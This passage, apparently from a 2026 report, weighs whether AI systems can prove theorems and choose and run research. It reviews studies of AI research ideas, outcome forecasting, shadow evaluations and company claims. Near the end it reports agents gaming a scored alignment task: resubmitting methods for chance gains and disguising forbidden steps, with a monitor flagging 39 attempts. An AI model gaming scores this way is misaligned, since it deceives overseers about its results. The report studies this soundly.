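Aaronson's complaint that skeptics replace each test as soon as AI passes it became much stronger after November. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that the proof could be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to AlphaGo's famous move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said people had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

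Forecasters didn't expect it. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. In October Tao speculated that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis around 2050.

But failing to predict a result is different from changing a standard to exclude it. Wolf said in advance that impressive proofs would not meet his standard, so he can say the same now without changing it. Blumberg said the Jacobian counterexample was exactly the kind of thing he would expect AI to be able to do, but this is less persuasive because he said it after the result.

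The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain for a skeptic who believed last summer that it would need new concepts and that AI could not produce them. One of those beliefs is false, unless Alpöge supplied the concepts himself. If the proof turns out to use only familiar ideas, this skeptic can give up the first belief and keep the second. But experts would then have been wrong about what one of the most studied problems in mathematics required, so their sense that some other problem needs a conceptual breakthrough would be weaker evidence that AI can't solve it.

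The opposite error is also possible. Problems that need new concepts may be rarer than mathematicians thought, and a very wide search through existing ideas may be enough to settle many of the problems that are still open. In that case, AI could transform the practice of mathematics without producing a concept of its own.

### Who asks the question

The questions came from people. Riemann, Erdős and Keller posed three of the problems, and the Clay Institute worded the Navier–Stokes problem. Work on the Jacobian counterexample began when a friend of Alpöge's asked about the conjecture. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test also uses questions that a person wrote. McBurnett repeats mathematicians' old saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures and the greatest write definitions. By that ranking, the results of 2026 show AI doing extremely well at proving theorems,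 the lowest of the three jobs.

The ranking is less reassuring than it sounds, because proving a hard theorem also involves conjecturing and defining things. Mathematicians guess which intermediate statements might be true and invent objects to connect them. In August Anthropic had Claude write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean over eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude's agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's. Claude probably did a great deal of conjecturing and defining, although it is hard to find among so many lines. The agents were following a proof that people had already found, so the project is better evidence that a model can break down a large task than that it can invent mathematics.

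In these cases, no model proposed a question that mathematicians then chose to work on. Pavel Etingof of MIT and the historian Slava Gerovitch expect AI to help people pose questions too, "by enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked". Etingof discloses that he has consulted for Anthropic since July. None of the year's results tests their prediction, because developers asked models to solve famous problems. To find out whether a model can propose questions that mathematicians want to work on, a developer could ask it for a hundred conjectures and count how many of them mathematicians took up.

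### Which skeptical premises survive

These results don't affect the first premise, that general intelligence includes the ability to change a field, because that premise is mainly a matter of definition.

The second premise, that present training doesn't give models this ability, is now weaker in mathematics. Wolf wanted a connection between fields that opens up new research, and the Riemann proof is closer to this than anything before it. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, said that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. If that happens, a skeptic would have to argue either that Alpöge made the important step or that new connections aren't enough. Both positions are reasonable in November 2026, but they are very different from the claim that models can only repeat what they have read.

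The third premise, that more of the same training won't be enough, has lost the most support, at least for proving theorems. AI went from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis in about ten months, and nobody has announced a new kind of learning that would explain it. But outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from scaling, because OpenAI used an unreleased model for its October results and Alpöge didn't say which version of Claude he used. Some of the gain may have come from better ways of running many agents together and checking their work in Lean.

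Marcus's *Two critical updates re* gives some evidence for this last explanation. In August OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved a number of open problems. Within a day, Alpöge replicated about half of the results using the publicly available Fable. Marcus inferred that OpenAI's real advance might have been finding which problems could be solved by search and verification, and he suspects that a person came up with that idea. If he is right, Astra was less impressive than it looked. But gradual refinement of existing tools would then have been enough to solve those problems, which a skeptic who expects a discontinuous breakthrough has to deny.

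Marcus also complained that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried, leaving "a numerator without a denominator". The same question applies to the 722 manuscripts. If the model attempted 1,000 problems, it succeeded on most of them, but if it attempted 100,000, it failed more than 99 percent of the time. When Lean accepts a proof, the number of attempts doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters for predicting how such a model would perform in a field where every failure takes a laboratory a month.

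The proof barely weakens Zahavy's argument about the jump to new axioms, because he already expected AI to master deduction and the proof rests on familiar axioms. His argument would be weakened more if experts found that Claude had invented a central object that no earlier work suggested. Sutton's argument fits the year's results very well, since most of the proofs came from models working with a checker.

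His argument also explains why the results don't carry over easily to other sciences. More than a year before anyone had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Loeffler and Stoll could write down exactly what one would have to establish. Nobody could have done that for general relativity in 1907, because most of the problem was working out what the theory had to contain.

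## How well AI systems choose and carry out research without a quick check

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Someone who proposes a new way to train a language model has to build it, run experiments and persuade other researchers that the results matter, which can take months. Early studies of AI doing this kind of work asked experts to judge ideas that models had written. Later ones trained models to predict how ideas would turn out, or gave AI agents whole projects.

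### Ideas before and after the experiments

The best-known early study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers to each write one idea for a better way to prompt language models. Claude wrote 4,000 ideas on each of the same topics, but only about 200 per topic remained after software removed near-duplicates. Claude then ranked those by comparing them in pairs. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing which were AI-written.

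The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The human ideas were a fairly weak baseline in this comparison. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked high or low, the groups agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) but barely with how feasible they found it (0.10).

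*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas were any good by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher was randomly assigned one idea, with 19 ideas coming from humans and 24 from the model. They spent about 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the results blind.

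| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 ideas in the study, those differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones.

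### Predicting which experiments will work

Published papers contain thousands of experimental results, which are better to learn from than first impressions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a model's safety training, and recorded which idea in each pair had won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each including at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The system could also search older papers.

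It picked the winner 77 percent of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to human experts, with five voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. Counting only the best-performing expert on each topic raises the human score to 27, although choosing those experts after seeing the results inflates it. However, the experts spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than researchers would normally spend before committing to months of work.

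The hardest test used unpublished projects from the experiment in which researchers carried out human and AI ideas. The system correctly predicted whether a new idea had beaten a standard method in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

This kind of training measures quality only by which method scores higher. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards. Such a predictor might have been useful even for some major advances, such as the transformer, which beat earlier translation systems on the benchmarks of its day. But the predictor takes the benchmark as given, so it can't be used to judge whether the benchmark is worth improving on. Nor could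 it have been used to assess continental drift in 1912, when there was no benchmark for theories about continents.

### Predicting which papers scientists will cite

Citations cover every field and don't require a benchmark. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's potential impact as its expected total of future citations. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and about the same time, and trained models to pick the more-cited paper in each pair based on the titles and abstracts.

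Their best model, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 69.7 to 82.7 percent accuracy, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6. It did just as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than anything in its training pairs. Larger models also did better. In one family, accuracy after training rose from 61.9 percent with 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5 percent with 32 billion. If citations measured taste, these results would strongly support Anthropic's suggestion that taste is just another capability.

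Tong and colleagues' tests come closer to measuring present opinion than lasting influence. A paper from 2025 has had little time to collect citations, so the model is predicting what scientists will notice quickly. It could also predict conference reviewers' scores and Altmetric scores, which track online attention, and Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that its judgment generalizes. But a model that had learned only what scientists currently find attractive would do well on all three measures. The improvement remained when they compared papers by the same author or on similar topics, so the model had learned more than which names and subjects are popular. Tong and colleagues accept that citations miss papers whose influence comes late. Some of those papers are among the most important for the question here.

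They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. Given a published paper, the second model writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each one with all the others:

reward = comparisons won / comparisons made

An idea that beats five of seven rivals scores 0.71. After this training, a panel of three other language models preferred the new model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with an ordinary model as the judge, one that hadn't learned from citations, the panel still preferred the trained model's ideas 73 percent of the time. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on any taste the judge had learned. Nobody has carried out the ideas, and the earlier experiment showed that first impressions of an idea can be misleading.

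A rubric used to reward research plans measures whether they follow current ideas of good practice, which is useful for ordinary research. But someone still has to apply the rubric, and language models may be poor at judging novelty, which matters most to the skeptics. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models' reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

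### Two projects graded by the people who did them first

Judging an idea tests only the start of a project, so some developers have tested the rest by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025 a workshop accepted one by the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers had started with 256 candidate papers and picked the best three by hand, so people supplied much of the taste. Acceptance is also partly luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

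In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade its work. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to tell when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, additional money for computing, and full internet access.

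Both authors rejected the results, giving them scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

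The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both authors said they resembled their own early approaches. The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on one after five hours and never tried the others. The agent working on tables dismissed six approaches in the first fourteen hours, using small tests on artificial data. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

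The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later made. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could become a reward for training better researchers. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

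It isn't obvious which ability the agents lacked. Kirgis and colleagues blame a lack of judgment and creative problem-solving, while some of their coauthors think the agents got stuck on their first conclusions. By this report's definitions, giving up on six approaches after small tests is a failure of taste, and not thinking of a better test is a failure of creativity. Verification seems to have been the agents' smallest problem, since they had fairly good criticism but didn't know what to do with it.

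In a second run of the tables project, GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's agent software, went wrong in a slightly different way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for the larger experiments it needed. It did find a real dataset to work with, and it honestly reported a negative result.

The study covered only two projects, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's answer to a question they had answered themselves. Several of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The most important gap is that no human tried either question under the same conditions. The original authors had months, and a good researcher with six days might also have produced something unpublishable, though they probably wouldn't have left half the budget unspent. Pilot runs with less reasoning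 produced much worse papers, so stronger models may well improve on these results.

### Ten problems with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better in a study where every attempt got a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set it to work on ten kinds of bad behavior in models, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing a method, trained the model for about half an hour and got a score back. It could then try again and could see what the other agents had found.

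The score came from three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator worked out how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

It then took the geometric mean of the shares. Because this multiplies the shares together, a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, so agents couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

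Scores rose on all ten problems. The top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to exploit the tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw results and couldn't revise their ideas. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact. Researchers normally make more than one attempt at a training method because even an expert's first attempt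 often fails.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by chance. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it really was.

Another result seems to bear more directly on taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need a person to set their direction. But people had already chosen the problems and benchmarks, and all the agents began with a survey of what human researchers had tried. The agents' choices were also quite conventional. For the problem of agreeing with users, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one published approach.

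Chen and colleagues also tried accepting a method only if an AI judge rated it new enough. The winning methods then scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In separate conversational tests, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking, but worse on agreeing with users.

When each attempt takes half an hour and gets a reliable score, an agent can recover from a bad choice by trying again, as in the earlier calculation of what taste is worth in compute. Chen and colleagues point out that trying again helps less with problems that appear only after days of work, because each attempt takes much longer. They suggest training models to forecast results, as Wen and colleagues did, so that agents could reserve long experiments for the most promising ideas.

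Some agents also cheated to raise their scores. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in a few it disguised a forbidden step in its description. None of these attempts became a reported result.

### What AI companies say about their own research

The companies that build AI systems use them for research every day, so they have far more experience with them than any outside researcher. They also have an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't check their figures.

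In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they don't measure Claude's share of the important decisions. If three quarters of the work were engineering, Claude could reach 26 percent by leading about a third of that and never choosing a research problem.

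OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI had earlier claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the claim doesn't appear in the 81-page document OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

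These statements fit the outside studies fairly well. In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI across the sciences, Jedlička (2026) concludes that the human scientist's role can already shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. The skeptics think setting the objective is the part that matters. People may still do it because models do it badly, or because companies want to decide what they work on, and OpenAI's statement is consistent with both explanations.

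### The enzyme system

Outside AI research, credit can be hard to assign even after a discovery. On September 23, 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reported that a group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

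If the group's account is right, people had decided the system was worth years of work before Claude was involved. Claude might still have supplied an important step, such as seeing what the findings meant. To judge that, an outsider would need to know exactly what the group told Claude and how it replied.

The case resembles a knowledge-cutoff test in which some of the answer has leaked. A scientist who asks a model for help usually explains what she has found and what she suspects, and a good summary of four years' work may contain most of the answer. This will happen more often as scientists use these systems more, so announced discoveries will become harder to use as evidence of what a model can do alone. Shadow evaluations avoid the problem because the original authors give the agent only the question.

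### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Models gain skill by training on tasks whose results can be checked quickly. If that skill carries over to research whose results can't, the skeptics' worries about taste will fade as training continues. The evidence so far is mixed.

Programming skill has clearly carried over to the engineering side of research, as the shadow evaluations showed. Reasoning skill carried over less well to predicting results, at least in 2025. Developers had trained o3 to reason through hard problems, but it did no better than guessing when asked which of two AI methods would work better.

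Judgment learned in one field seems to help in others, at least for predicting citations. When Tong and colleagues trained a version of their 30-billion-parameter judge only on computer science papers, its accuracy on physics papers rose by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 16.8 when they trained it on all fields.

The two studies that used Claude Opus 4.8 offer the most suggestive comparison. The model beat experienced researchers' first attempts when it had a score to improve, but without one it wrote two papers that were judged clear rejections. The studies also differ in other ways, though. Chen and colleagues asked only for a better score, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper worthy of a leading conference.

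A cleaner test would keep the task the same and take away the score. Chen and colleagues could rerun their experiment but hide every result on the scored benchmarks until the end, so an agent would have to design its own tests and submit one method. If it did almost as well as before, it must have learned judgment that works without a score. If it did no better than the human researchers, who also had one attempt, most of its earlier success came from seeing the score. In a slightly similar test, they stopped the agents working on one problem from reading one another's results, and the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. But this was a single run, and each agent could still see its own scores.

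*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research people can't easily supervise could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. This is more dangerous than failing to find a solution, which does limited harm because everyone knows the researcher has failed. The failures in the shadow evaluations were easy to see because the graders had spent months on the same questions and the papers were badly written. Better training could fix the writing well before it fixes the judgment, and a new question would have no graders who had already worked on it.
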